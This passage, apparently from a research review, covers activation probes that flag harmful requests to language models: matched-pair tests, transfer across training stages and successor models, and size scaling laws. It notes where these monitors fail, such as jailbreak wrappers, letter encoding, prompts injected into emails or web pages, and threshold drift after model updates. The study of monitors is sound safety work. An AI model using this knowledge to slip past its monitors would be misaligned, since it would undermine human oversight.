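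AUROC also fell because the matched test disguised the harmful requests as well as making the harmless ones more sensitive. Llama Guard, a dedicated classifier, flagged about 98% of AdvBench prompts but only about 65% of the disguised requests in the first 43 pairs, so the disguise made detection harder for it too. It is unclear how much of the probes' loss came from the disguise and how much from the shared topic.

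*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) found a related shortcut in detectors meant to detect when a scenario violated a particular rule. Deleting the rule changed their mean AUROC by only 0.003. The detectors were probably picking out scenarios that sound like violations of some rule, which works well when most such scenarios do break the rule in question.

### Probes trained on better examples

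A revised version of *The Entanglement Wall* suggests that much of the difficulty came from the training data and the fitting method. For this version, Schwarz reviewed every pair by hand and kept 450 in four sets, without using probe or safety-classifier scores to select them. The main set has 70 newly generated pairs, so its results are not directly comparable with those for the earlier 70. In an independent check, a language model agreed with 94% of the labels but classified only 72% of the pairs, across both orders of presentation, as having the same request frame.

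Logistic probes trained on the separate collections reached an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.89 on the 70 new pairs, in five models with up to 32 billion parameters. They scored the harmful request above its harmless twin in 94% to 97% of pairs. Classifiers trained on word or character counts from the same collections reached only about 0.54 and 0.57. The activations therefore held information about a request's purpose that carried over to the new pairs and that word and character counts did not capture.

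The thresholds carried over less well. The logistic probes flagged between 43% and 67% of the harmful requests and at most 7% of the twins. They flagged none of the 250 safe XSTest prompts, on which the probes of Wang and colleagues had raised many false alarms. A high threshold can also produce a clean result on XSTest, so such a result doesn't prove that a probe reads intent.

Schwarz then fitted probes to a broader collection of 4,082 requests in 43 categories, with labels checked by hand. One method averaged the hidden states over the request's tokens, reduced them to at most 150 dimensions and applied a version of Fisher's discriminant. These probes never saw the matched pairs in training. On the 70 pairs they had an AUROC of 0.945 to 0.974 and ranked every harmful request above its twin. On a larger set of 217 pairs, the contrast with the difference of means was just as clear:

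| Model | Difference of means from separate collections: harmful caught / twins flagged | Fisher's discriminant from the broader collection: harmful caught / twins flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% / 99.5% | 85% / 7% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% / 99% | 85% / 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89% / 62% | 81% / 5% |

Both the data and the fitting method differ between the two columns, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more. Schwarz also chose this method after seeing how well it ranked the pairs, so it may do worse on new pairs. Even so, a flat boundary can separate most of these requests from their twins, so a probe's failure to transfer from AdvBench-style data is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the difference.

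Training on the pairs themselves raised AUROC further. Logistic probes reached 0.986 to 0.995 on held-out pairs from the main set and 0.939 to 0.982 on two other sets. But probes can also learn shortcuts from matched pairs, such as the verbs "analyse" or "review" if the harmless twin usually contains them. In the earlier version of the paper, the AUROC of linear probes trained on the pairs fell from about 0.9 to between 0.72 and 0.78 when Schwarz held out whole batches of generated pairs. The same probes flagged 80% to 93% of the safe XSTest prompts as harmful. These probes had apparently learned something about how each batch was written as well as about harm.

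### Word counts and stronger text classifiers

Public collections often make a text-only baseline hard to beat. For that reason, *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) built its own pairs, including general-harm pairs, in which only the deciding words differ. What a text-only baseline rules out depends on how much of the text it uses. Consider two invented requests:

- Help me stop a man who wants to rob my sister.
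- Help me rob a man who wants to stop my sister.

If two requests contain exactly the same words in a different order, a classifier that counts single words must give them the same score. A probe that tells them apart is using word order. A sentence-embedding classifier can also use word order, since it first turns the text into a vector with a separate neural network.

Mishra and colleagues compared probes on 15 chat models with classifiers based on sentence embeddings or weighted word counts. The tests used harmful and harmless requests that had been reworded, framed persuasively or given jailbreak-style additions. Linear probes at the request's last token did about as well as sentence-embedding classifiers trained on the same examples. Latent Guard, a monitor that compares a request's hidden states with the averages for harmful and harmless requests across all layers, did worse than the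 word-count classifier in every model.

A probe that ties with a sentence-embedding classifier may still detect more than surface wording, because all the evidence of intent in a request lies in its text, and a good text classifier can learn to use it. But the tie weakens the claim that a large chat model's activations give a monitor a deeper judgement of harm than a much smaller text model can provide. Similarly, the revised *Entanglement Wall* reports that adding activations to a text-based predictor gave no measurable gain in AUROC within its matched pairs, even though probes trained elsewhere had transferred to those pairs far better than word counts.

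These results are consistent with each other if a probe's direction combines several features in proportions that depend on the training examples. A probe fitted to AdvBench and Alpaca can rely on form, words and topic, because all three predict the label. Hard negatives make those features less useful, so the fitted direction puts more weight on the request's purpose. Wang and colleagues claim that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing, but their experiments don't support a claim that broad, since they did not train on harmless requests that shared the form of the harmful ones. Their warning still applies to any study that uses only easy negatives to conclude that a model recognizes intent.

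### Text appended before the reading

Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models directly whether requests from Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench were harmful, and the models classified 96.5% to 100% of them correctly. They conclude that the models understand harmfulness and that probes fail to capture this understanding. The comparison is not quite fair to the probes, because the models classified the original requests, not the cleaned versions that the probes had misclassified.

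In a harder test in the revised *Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz showed Qwen2.5-32B both requests in each of 151 matched pairs and asked which would be more harmful to fulfil. The model chose correctly in 97.7% of presentations, while a difference-of-means probe on the same model ranked 87.4% of the pairs correctly. Inserting a space between all the letters lowered the probe's accuracy to 79.5%, while the model's was 98.3%. Part of the probe's drop may be an artefact, because it used only the first 64 tokens and the extra spaces pushed the rest of each request past that limit. The model also had the advantage of seeing both requests together.

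David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tested whether asking the model to classify a request could help a probe. They appended up to 29 tokens after the user's request and read the hidden state at the last one. One version told the model to begin its response by classifying the input as malicious or benign. Another used the meaningless labels A and B. For comparison, other versions contained an unrelated fact about the ocean or an instruction to read the message carefully.

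The experiment used 13 benchmarks, nine of which contain malicious requests. For each of the nine, a probe trained on the other benchmarks ranked the malicious requests against a shared pool of harmless ones. The table gives the average change in AUROC, in percentage points, relative to requests without added text.

| Added text | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated fact | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
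| Instruction to read carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

The instruction to classify the request as malicious or benign improved the probes' AUROC in 22 of the 27 combinations of model and benchmark. AUROC rose most where the original probe was weak. On HarmBench, for example, it rose from 0.81 to 0.91 for Llama. Qwen's probes were already good, and their AUROC changed little.

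The added text is the same for every request, so it contains no information about which requests are harmful. It also can't change the hidden states of the request's own tokens, because those tokens come before it. The gain must therefore come from the added positions, where attention gathers information from the request and the layers combine it into a form that a linear probe can use.

A model's hidden states can contain all the information needed to judge a request before the model has combined it into a judgement at any one position. At the request's last token, the model may have represented the topic, the action and the person affected, but not yet whether the request is harmful. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the features at that position. If it fails there, harmful and benign requests may still become linearly separable a few tokens later.

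The clearest sign of such a change is in Gemma. Without added text, the directions that separated malicious from benign requests in different benchmarks had an average cosine of 0.18 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). With a classification instruction added, the average was 0.90. The instruction also raised the AUROC from 0.74 to about 0.93 when a direction fitted on the other sources was used to separate the malicious requests of a new source. However, any added text, including the fact about the ocean, produced most of the AUROC gain. Some of the gain may come from reading every request at the same final token, which removes differences caused by the last word. That doesn't explain the improvement in Llama, where a classification instruction helped but unrelated text didn't.

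Surprisingly, the labels A and B worked almost as well as "malicious" and "benign". David and Fomin do not settle whether an instruction to classify makes many properties of a request easier to read or specifically activates what the model learned in safety training. Naming the real classes mattered more at strict thresholds. In Llama, naming them raised the average true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate by 19.6 percentage points, while using A and B lowered it by 8.4 points.

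David and Fomin's results are a strong reply to Wang and colleagues in one respect, because probes trained on several sources rank requests from unseen sources well, and appending a short instruction improves them. The A and B labels also show that this gain doesn't depend on putting words about attacks into the prompt. But the results don't show that the probe is unaffected by alarming words in the request itself. The shared harmless pool draws on ordinary chat and instructions, so a probe could do well by detecting topic, and David and Fomin accordingly don't claim that theirs detects true harmfulness. Appending the same instruction to matched pairs would better test whether it helps a probe detect intent.

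A model can also compute things when instructed that it does not compute in normal use. David and Fomin discard the added positions before the model answers, so that monitoring does not change the answer. The model therefore answers without the extra computation that made the request easier to classify. Accurate probe readings after an instruction to classify show that the model can make the distinction when prompted, but they may overstate how far it had made the distinction when it began to answer.

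## When the separation appears in training, and whether it survives later training

Developers train chat models in stages. Pretraining produces the base model, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it on example conversations, usually including refusals. Next, preference training, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning often follows. The evidence suggests that harmful and harmless requests become separable before these later stages, so a successful probe is not necessarily a sign of safety training.

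### A probe that works on an untrained model

In a 2026 technical report on the forum LessWrong, Maruyama and Pace tracked the separation through 39 checkpoints (saved copies) of OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The checkpoints run from the random initial weights to the finished Instruct model. At each one, they computed a difference of means between Alpaca instructions and harmful prompts from BeaverTails, with a separate direction for each of seven categories, such as violence, financial crime and privacy violation. They used layer 15 throughout because it gave the highest AUROC in the Instruct model.

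On new prompts from the same two datasets, AUROC was very high even near initialisation, when the model had learned almost nothing. A network with random weights still gives each token its own vector, so two sets of prompts with different vocabularies have different average hidden states, and a linear classifier can use this difference to separate them.

The high early scores mostly disappeared under tighter controls. When a language model rewrote the test prompts in different vocabulary, AUROC at early checkpoints fell from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some categories. AUROC for violence and privacy stayed close to 1.0 even at initialisation, so the rewritten prompts must still have contained some cue.

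Maruyama and Pace also used the altered requests of Wang and colleagues, in which "bomb" becomes "bread", and measured how well each direction ranked the originals above the altered versions. Wang and colleagues had not reported this comparison. AUROC was near chance at initialisation and rose fairly steadily with training. The two versions of a request have the same form, so the later directions must respond to more than form. They may still respond only to dangerous words, since those were what the alteration removed. When the altered requests were also paraphrased, high scores reappeared early in training, because harmful and harmless requests now differed in sentence structure.

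A control with random labels gave a mean AUROC of 0.51 over 20 runs, close to the expected 0.5. But the runs varied much more at late checkpoints, where some random labellings scored high by chance, so a single run with shuffled labels is a poor control for a fully trained model.

### The shift at supervised fine-tuning

Maruyama and Pace then compared the directions from different checkpoints. The directions fall into three groups: early and middle pretraining, late pretraining, and everything from SFT onward. The largest single shift comes between the base model and the SFT checkpoint, and the new direction mostly persists through DPO and the final Instruct model. The number of training steps between the base and SFT checkpoints is unknown, and a large number could account for some of the shift.

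The shift is probably not specific to harm. It appears in all seven categories at once, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found a similar shift in OLMo, in a direction related to whether a prompt is a test. At 7B, the base model's direction had a cosine of 0.72 with the directions after SFT, after DPO and in the reasoning version, which had cosines of at least 0.998 with one another.

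The model's answers also change most at this stage. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested OLMo 3 7B on two sets of harmful requests:

| Unsafe answers | Base | After SFT | Final Instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench | 39.0% | 3.0% | 3.9% |
| AILuminate | 35.4% | 4.8% | 9.8% |

The harmfulness direction hardly moved between SFT and the final model, but the unsafe rate on AILuminate doubled, so a stable direction doesn't guarantee that the model's behaviour will stay the same.

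Steering gives better evidence of when a meaningful direction forms. Maruyama and Pace added directions taken from six checkpoints to the Instruct model, which normally refused about 31% of a mixed set of harmful and harmless questions. The earliest directions made its answers incoherent, and rescaling them did not give reliable control over refusal. Directions from about step 100,000 of pretraining onward changed the refusal rate modestly but predictably (the first stage of pretraining runs past step 900,000). Directions taken after SFT had a much stronger effect.

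Directions also became reusable as probes at about this time. Those from step 80,000 onward still ranked prompts well when applied after post-training, while those from steps 1,000 and 10,000 did not. However, this test used the original BeaverTails and Alpaca prompts, on which even the untrained model's direction eventually reached a high AUROC when applied to later checkpoints.

### Moving a probe to a successor model

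Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, trained probes on base models to predict information that the instruction-tuned versions refuse to give, and found that the probes sometimes work on those versions too. Tsatsos tested probes for harmful requests, and included a more drastic kind of further training called distillation, in which a model is trained on a stronger model's outputs. The Chinese company DeepSeek had fine-tuned several base models on 800,000 samples curated with its reasoning model R1, which writes out its reasoning at length before it answers.

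For each of four base models, Tsatsos trained a logistic probe on XSTest and applied it unchanged to two successors, the R1-distilled model and the developer's own instruction-tuned model. The rotation in the table is the angle between the base model's difference of means and the successor's. The other columns give the probe's AUROC on the successor minus its AUROC on the base model.

| Base model | Successor | Rotation | Change on XSTest | Change on OR-Bench |
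|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | distilled | 34.9° | −0.003 | −0.010 |
| | instruction-tuned | 33.6° | −0.006 | +0.016 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | distilled | 35.1° | −0.011 | +0.042 |
| | instruction-tuned | 24.2° | +0.017 | +0.024 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | distilled | 31.2° | +0.003 | +0.011 |
| | instruction-tuned | 17.4° | +0.027 | +0.053 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | distilled | 30.5° | +0.010 | −0.015 |
| | instruction-tuned | 17.1° | +0.006 | +0.011 |

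The probes lost at most 0.015 AUROC, and most gained. The XSTest results alone can't rule out a somewhat larger loss, because the interval for the distilled Qwen2.5-Math model extends to −0.045, but the results were similar across all four model families and on the second dataset. The size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUROC.

Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". Distillation rotated most of them about as much as the harm direction, so the rotation was not specific to harm. In a preliminary run, models trained from the same base models by reinforcement learning alone had barely changed, so they could not be used to test whether a probe survives change.

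### Why a rotated direction can leave a probe intact

Suppose that in a base model the mean activations for harmful and harmless requests differ by 10 units, only along the first coordinate, and the probe uses only that coordinate. Further training adds a gap of 7 units along the second coordinate. This rotates the difference of means by 35°, from (10, 0) to (10, 7), but the gap along the first coordinate is still 10. If the spread of the probe's scores hasn't changed, the old probe works exactly as well as before. A new probe could do better by also using the second coordinate.

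Something similar seems to have happened in these models. In all eight successors, a newly trained probe scored 0.003 to 0.052 higher than the base model's probe had on the base model. The base model's probe missed some of the separation in the successors, but it separated harmful from benign requests nearly as well as it had in the base model.

Tsatsos compared this missed share with the result expected from the angle alone, using the same cosine rule as for the two directions 73° apart. For the distilled Llama model, a newly trained probe has an AUROC of 0.930, which puts the classes 2.09 standard deviations apart if scores are normally distributed. Multiplying by cos 35.1°, or 0.82, gives a separation of 1.71 and an AUROC of 0.886, so by this rule the rotation lowers the AUROC by only about 0.04.

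The transferred probe reached 0.897. Across the four distilled models, transferred probes kept 88% to 98% of the available distance, compared with the 82% to 86% predicted from the angles. In the invented example, the old probe would also do better than the cosine prediction if requests varied widely along the second coordinate, because the extra 7 units would then add little to a new probe. These estimates are rough, and in the instruction-tuned models transferred probes did better than predicted in some cases and worse in others. Larger rotations can still harm a transferred probe's performance, as the 73° rotation in Gemma-3 did.

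### What a reused probe still gets wrong

A probe that transfers well also keeps its weaknesses. The base-model probes' advantage over a text-only classifier was already smaller on OR-Bench than on XSTest in most families, and for Llama the two confidence intervals overlapped. At their default threshold, the probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions, so their false alarms came mainly from harmless prompts that sound harmful. On the distilled models, they flagged 38–68% of those OR-Bench prompts, up from 29–42%, although their AUROC hardly changed.

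Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, then replaced the model with a later public version. In 10 of 18 comparisons the false-positive rate at least doubled, and in one it fell by half or more. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. No AUROC moved by more than 0.0058, so checking only the AUROC would have missed these changes. Resetting the threshold on stored benign prompts brought the rate back to its target without new labels.

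Model updates can also make probes worse at ranking harmful requests above benign ones. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, applied frozen probes to two chat models after quantisation, which stores weights less precisely, and after fine-tuning with small added sets of weights. Harmfulness probes lost at least 0.05 AUROC in 36% of cases, but probes trained on XSTest did so in only 8%, so Tsatsos's choice of XSTest may have made reuse look easier than it usually is. Quantisation alone rarely harmed the probes. Fine-tuning can still harm XSTest probes, however. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports a drop of 8.1 points in Qwen2.5-7B after fine-tuning on 256 examples to strengthen refusal.

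The token position at which a probe reads activations may also matter. Duan used the template's last token, while Tsatsos used requests without a template. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* found that when fine-tuning had weakened refusal, frozen probes still separated harmful from benign requests at the request itself, but much less well at the template's last token. In Duan's tests, retrained probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so the signal had mostly moved rather than disappeared.

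*UpSafe°C* (2025) used probes to find layers important for safety and got less consistent results from R1-distilled models than from their instruction-tuned counterparts. Tsatsos's newly trained probes also scored slightly lower on the distilled model than on the instruction-tuned one in three of four families. But they scored at least as high as probes on the base model, so distillation had not reduced the separation below the base model's level.

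### What pretraining supplies

Tsatsos's probes already worked well on the four base models, and later training added little to their AUROC on XSTest. Much of the separation in a chat model therefore comes from pretraining. Finding a probe that separates harmful from harmless requests doesn't show that the model has had safety training or that the training worked.

Base models have still learned something about refusing. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found refusal phrases at the start of 21% of the base Llama-3.1-8B's replies to harmful prompts. But later training changed the direction that controls refusal. Adding the base model's refusal direction to the Instruct model made it refuse only 8% of harmless prompts, compared with 100% for the Instruct model's own direction. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, also compared three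 ways of teaching refusal and found that they produced different internal computations.

Pretraining data affects how clearly a model represents harm. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) compared models of about a billion parameters trained with and without added toxic text. Probes detected toxicity slightly but reliably better in the models trained with the added toxic text.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and varied when the data began to include refusals and harmful passages rewritten with warnings. The earlier these appeared, the better a linear probe separated safe from harmful web text. The effect was small unless harmful passages also carried a special tag, which trained the model directly to mark them. An earlier start also meant more safety data in total, so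 timing may not fully explain the effect.

The models that had the safety data from the start of pretraining showed the cleanest separation, but with ordinary sampling they produced more harmful completions than models that received the data only after 20% or 60% of pretraining.

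## How separability changes with model size

If most of the separation between harmful and harmless requests comes from pretraining, larger base models might separate them more cleanly. Wu and Wei tested this in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, using probes on 20 base models from five families, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Probe error fell along a predictable curve as model size increased. The steepness of the curve depended on the model family and how the harmful request was presented.

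### Pairs that small models get wrong

A size trend can only appear on a test that small models partly fail. Wu and Wei first tried 26 public safety datasets. On the 14 where they could also score a word-count classifier, its AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 1.00. With only 32 labelled examples, probes on Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.90 on seven of those 14.

They therefore built six datasets of matched pairs, each with up to a million labels for training and 36,000 examples for testing. "Truth" pairs short true statements with false versions, such as a sentence naming the army in which a man served and the same sentence with the wrong service. In "sycophancy", an assistant agrees with a user's claim, which is either true or false. "Policy violation" presents content with a rule that it either breaks or doesn't break. The other three datasets, "general harm", "jailbreak" and "prompt injection", pair harmful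 requests with similar harmless ones.

For the general-harm pairs, Wu and Wei collected about 184,000 requests from 31 public sources, including AdvBench and HarmBench. Anthropic's model Claude rewrote each request as a real person might type it, then wrote a harmless version, keeping as many words as possible. For example, Claude rewrote a request for how to make counterfeit money as "tell me which printer turns out passable twenty pound notes at home", then replaced "twenty pound" with "stage money" in the harmless version. Half the pairs differ by seven words or fewer.

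While Claude wrote the pairs, a program counted words that kept appearing in only the harmful or only the harmless request, so that later pairs could use them in the other. This reduced the imbalance but didn't remove it. Among about 523,000 finished pairs, those with "never" only in the harmful request outnumbered those with it only in the harmless request by 7,377. The filters also rejected harmless requests that contained phrases such as "without getting caught", so any such phrase left in the data is a sign of a harmful request.

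Wu and Wei trained two kinds of probe. The last-token probe is a logistic regression on the hidden state of the template's last token in a single layer. The other, CC++, follows the design of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++. It computes a score for every token from all layers, smooths the scores along the text and takes the highest. On Qwen2.5-7B, the last-token probe has 3,584 weights and CC++ has 100,352. The results below are for CC++ unless otherwise stated.

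### The size law

With a million labels, the probe error on the truth dataset fell from 0.18 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.056 in the largest. A power law fits the seven sizes closely:

E(N) = A N^(−α).

The equation E = AN^(−α) relates the probe error E to the number of parameters N, in billions. A is the predicted error of a model with one billion parameters, and α determines how fast the error falls as N grows. Taking logarithms gives log E = log A − α log N, so the predicted errors lie on a straight line with slope −α when both axes are logarithmic.

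For truth, A = 0.147 and α = 0.216. Each doubling of model size therefore multiplies the error by 2^(−α) ≈ 0.86, reducing it by about 14%. Halving the error requires a model 2^(1/α) ≈ 25 times as large.

A plot of AUROC would seem to level off under the same law, because doubling the model from 1B to 2B parameters adds 0.020, while doubling it from 32B to 64B adds only 0.010.

### The label law

A probe with few training examples doesn't reach E(N). Its error starts at 0.5, the value for guessing, and falls towards E(N) as the number of labels grows:

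E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N).

D is the number of labelled training examples, and B is a constant that all sizes in a family share for a given task and probe. The term 0.5 − E(N) is the gap between the error rate of guessing and the lowest error rate possible with the model. The fraction after it is the share of that gap that remains. It equals 1 when D is zero and approaches 0 as D grows.

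For truth, B is about 3,400. For a hypothetical model with four billion parameters, E(N) is 0.11, and the fraction equals one half when D = B/√N = 3,400/√4 = 1,700. The error should therefore fall to 0.305, halfway between 0.5 and 0.11, with 1,700 labels, and to about 0.145 with 17,000.

The square root comes from the measurements. Wu and Wei estimated the halfway point separately for each Qwen2.5 model and found that it fell from about 8,200 labels at 0.5B to 240 at 72B. The slope on logarithmic axes was −0.51, with a standard error of 0.15. Other families gave exponents from 0.11 to 0.64, so √N is a useful compromise across families. The label law is also less accurate than the size law, with a typical miss of 0.030 on truth and a worst miss of 0.115. Because larger models approach their best error with fewer labels, a comparison that uses only a few hundred labels can exaggerate their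 advantage.

### Harmful requests, plain and wrapped

The jailbreak and prompt-injection datasets reuse the harmful requests and their benign twins, but put both requests in each pair inside the same surrounding text. The jailbreak dataset either places a request in one of 257 public templates, such as a role-play persona with no rules, or encodes it, for example by replacing letters with digits. About one example in five is encoded. One harmful request is for supermarkets with self-checkouts where a customer can scan one item and bag five without anyone objecting. In its benign twin, the customer scans one item and bags five bags of their own.

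The prompt-injection dataset hides the requests in material that an AI agent might read, such as an email or a web page. The label in both datasets is whether the enclosed request is harmful, so detecting that a jailbreak or an injection is present does not improve a probe's accuracy.

The table gives the fitted constants for Qwen2.5. The last three columns apply the size law to the models' exact parameter counts.

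| Dataset | A | α | B | Error removed per doubling | Error at 0.5B | Error at 7B | Error at 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 0.054 | 0.412 | 112 | 25% | 0.072 | 0.023 | 0.009 |
| Prompt injection | 0.093 | 0.189 | 111 | 12% | 0.106 | 0.063 | 0.041 |
| Jailbreak | 0.172 | 0.207 | 2,135 | 13% | 0.199 | 0.113 | 0.071 |
| Truth | 0.147 | 0.216 | 3,427 | 14% | 0.171 | 0.095 | 0.058 |

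Plain harmful requests become separable much faster than true and false statements do as models grow. Halving the error takes a model 5.4 times as large for plain harmful requests, but about 28 times as large for jailbreaks, which put the same kind of request inside a wrapper. The wrapper multiplies the error by 2.8 in the smallest model and by 7.7 in the largest, although the absolute gap narrows from 0.127 to 0.062.

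One likely reason is that a wrapper can raise the score of the request inside it, as a sensitive topic can. A harmless request wrapped in a persona with no morals can then score higher than a harmful one in a milder wrapper. Encoding may also matter, because a model that can't decode a request can't represent its harm. The fitted error combines encoded and readable requests, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

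The learning curves show the same contrast. This table gives the number of labels each Qwen2.5 model needed to reach an error of 0.10, which is an AUROC of 0.90. A dash means a million labels were not enough.

| Dataset | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 560,000 | 7,100 | 1,400 | 920 | 460 | 350 | 120 |
| Prompt injection | – | 270,000 | 15,000 | 8,200 | 5,300 | 2,400 | 1,300 |
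| Jailbreak | – | – | – | – | 96,000 | 29,000 | 20,000 |

The simple label law describes general harm poorly, with a worst miss of 0.122. For the 7B model with 920 labels, it predicts an error of 0.04, less than half the measured 0.10. Wu and Wei's extended version adds a steepness g:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B^g / (B^g + (D√N)^g).

With g = 0.42 and B = 53, it predicts 0.10 for the same case, and it is off by at most 0.030 on general harm. When g is below 1, the error falls quickly at first and then slowly for a long time. The 0.5B model needed 560,000 labels to reach an error of 0.10, and its fitted error at a million labels is 0.072, so it was evidently still improving near the end. More labels might therefore help small models more than large ones, in which case the true slope for general harm is somewhat flatter than 0.412.

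### What the general-harm score may include

The very low errors of the largest models deserve some caution. A separate label check flagged 5.3% of the general-harm pairs, mostly because the harmful request seemed too mild or unclear, and Wu and Wei kept those pairs in the dataset. If the flagged harmful requests had scored no differently from harmless ones, half of their comparisons would have been in the wrong order, giving an error of about 0.026. The fitted error at 72B is 0.009, so the probe must rank most of them as labelled. This may be because even mildly harmful requests score above harmless ones, but the probe may also have learned how Claude tends to write each side of a pair.

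The split between training and test data could also contribute to this. Wu and Wei kept both members of a pair in the same split, but Claude wrote an average of nearly three pairs per source request, so rewrites of one request can appear in both training and test data. The same jailbreak template can also appear in both. The truth dataset has a stricter split, with entire types of fact reserved for testing. The laws for harmful requests therefore describe how well a probe separates new examples of a familiar kind. On requests from a new source, the error could be higher or fall more slowly with model size.

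### How much the slope varies between families

On every one of the six tasks, in all five families and with both types of probe, the fitted error fell as models grew. The rate varied widely. On truth, each doubling of size removed these shares of the error:

| Family | Number of sizes | Largest ÷ smallest | CC++ | Last-token probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4 | 12 | 24% | 28% |
| Gemma-4 | 4 | 6.1 | 21% | 27% |
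| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 147 | 14% | 18% |
| OLMo-3 | 2 | 4.4 | 11% | 18% |
| Ministral-3 | 3 | 3.6 | 7% | 4% |

Some of these slopes rest on very little data. The OLMo-3 slope comes from only two models, and a straight line fits any two points exactly, so it can't show whether the law has the right form. To see how many sizes a reliable slope requires, Wu and Wei refitted the law to every run of consecutive Qwen2.5 sizes. Pairs gave values of α from −0.08 to 0.57, and in the negative case the larger model had the higher error. Runs of four sizes, in which the largest model was at least about ten times the size of the smallest, gave 0.17 to 0.25. A study that compares only a 7B model with a 14B model could therefore find anything from a slight rise in error to a steep fall, even in a family where the overall trend is clear.

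Larger models had lower error even when the number of layers was the same. The study includes three pairs of models that differ in size but not in layer count, such as Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B, which have 28 layers each. In these pairs, error was lower in the larger model by the amount the size law predicts. This suggests that the trend doesn't arise only because larger models usually have more layers for CC++ to read.

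The gap between CC++, which reads all tokens and layers, and the last-token probe, which reads a single hidden state, shrinks as models get larger. On the truth task with a million labels, CC++ had an AUROC 0.08 higher than the last-token probe in the 0.5B Qwen2.5 model, but less than 0.005 higher in the 32B and 72B models. In the large models, the single hidden state therefore contained nearly all the information about truth that CC++ could extract.

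### Predicting a larger model from smaller ones

Wu and Wei tested the size law by fitting it to the smallest three or more models of a family and predicting the error of the next larger one. Of 72 predictions, 72% were within 0.02 of the measured error and 97% within 0.05.

Models of neighbouring sizes have similar errors, so even guessing that the next model will have the same error as the last is often close. By a stricter test, the law is within 25% of the measured error in 72% of cases, and the no-change guess in 49%. The law's advantage grows when the gap in model size is larger. When fitted to the 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B models of Qwen2.5, it predicted the errors of the 32B and 72B models to within 0.02 in 68% of cases, compared with 23% for the no-change guess.

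A margin of 0.02 is generous when errors are small. For general harm at 72B, the fitted error is 0.009, so a prediction of 0.028 would count as correct despite being about three times as high. Whole learning curves are harder to predict than the error at a million labels, and only 47% of the curve predictions were within 0.02.

### Does the width of the hidden state explain the trend?

Larger models have wider hidden states, with 896 coordinates in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 8,192 in Qwen2.5-72B. Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025), in *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, propose that a flat boundary can separate abstract concepts only if the activation space is large enough.

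Teo and colleagues tested how separability changes with model size using emotion instead of harmfulness, because some of the small models they wanted to compare have no safety-trained version. Their prompts described pleasant events, such as a message from a crush, or unpleasant ones, such as someone failing to turn up. They trained linear probes on the last token's hidden state in the last layer, then tested them on prompts about emotions absent from the training data. Accuracy was clearly higher in models whose hidden states had more than about 2,000 dimensions than in narrower ones. When they plotted the hidden states along the two directions of greatest variation, pleasant and unpleasant prompts overlapped in the narrow models but formed distinct clusters by the last layer in models with over 3,000 dimensions.

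This agrees with the general trend in Wu and Wei's results, but there is no sign of a threshold near 2,000 dimensions for harm. The size law gives an AUROC of about 0.93 on general harm for the 0.5B Qwen2.5 model, which has only 896 dimensions. Overlap in a two-dimensional plot is also weak evidence that no boundary exists. In another of Teo and colleagues' plots, harmful and safe prompts in Gemma-1.1-7B-IT overlapped along two directions, but a third direction separated them.

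Using the last layer may have made the trend for emotion steeper, because it puts small models at a disadvantage. For truth, Wu and Wei found that the best single layer was 64% to 80% of the way through every Qwen2.5 model. Using that layer instead of the last one lowered the error by 0.084 in the 0.5B model but by only 0.018 in the 72B model.

Teo and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument, based on Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of classifiers can fit random labels. For linear classifiers whose weight vector has length at most L, with n normally distributed examples in d dimensions, it is at most about

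L √(d/n).

The bound describes the flexibility of the probe, which can fit meaningless labels too, and doesn't show that a wider model represents a concept more clearly. Wu and Wei found that between 0.5B and 72B, the number of weights in the CC++ probe rose from 21,504 to 655,360, while the halfway point on truth fell from about 8,200 labels to 240. If flexibility were the main effect, probes on wider models should need more labels to rule out accidental fits, so something in the larger models' hidden states must make the distinction easier to learn.

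It is unresolved whether separability depends on width itself or on model size more generally. Across the model families and tasks Wu and Wei studied, width predicted the error of a model left out of the fit about as well as parameter count did, and both predicted it better than the number of layers. The effects of width and parameter count are hard to tell apart because the two rise together within a family.

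### Clean separation as a weakness

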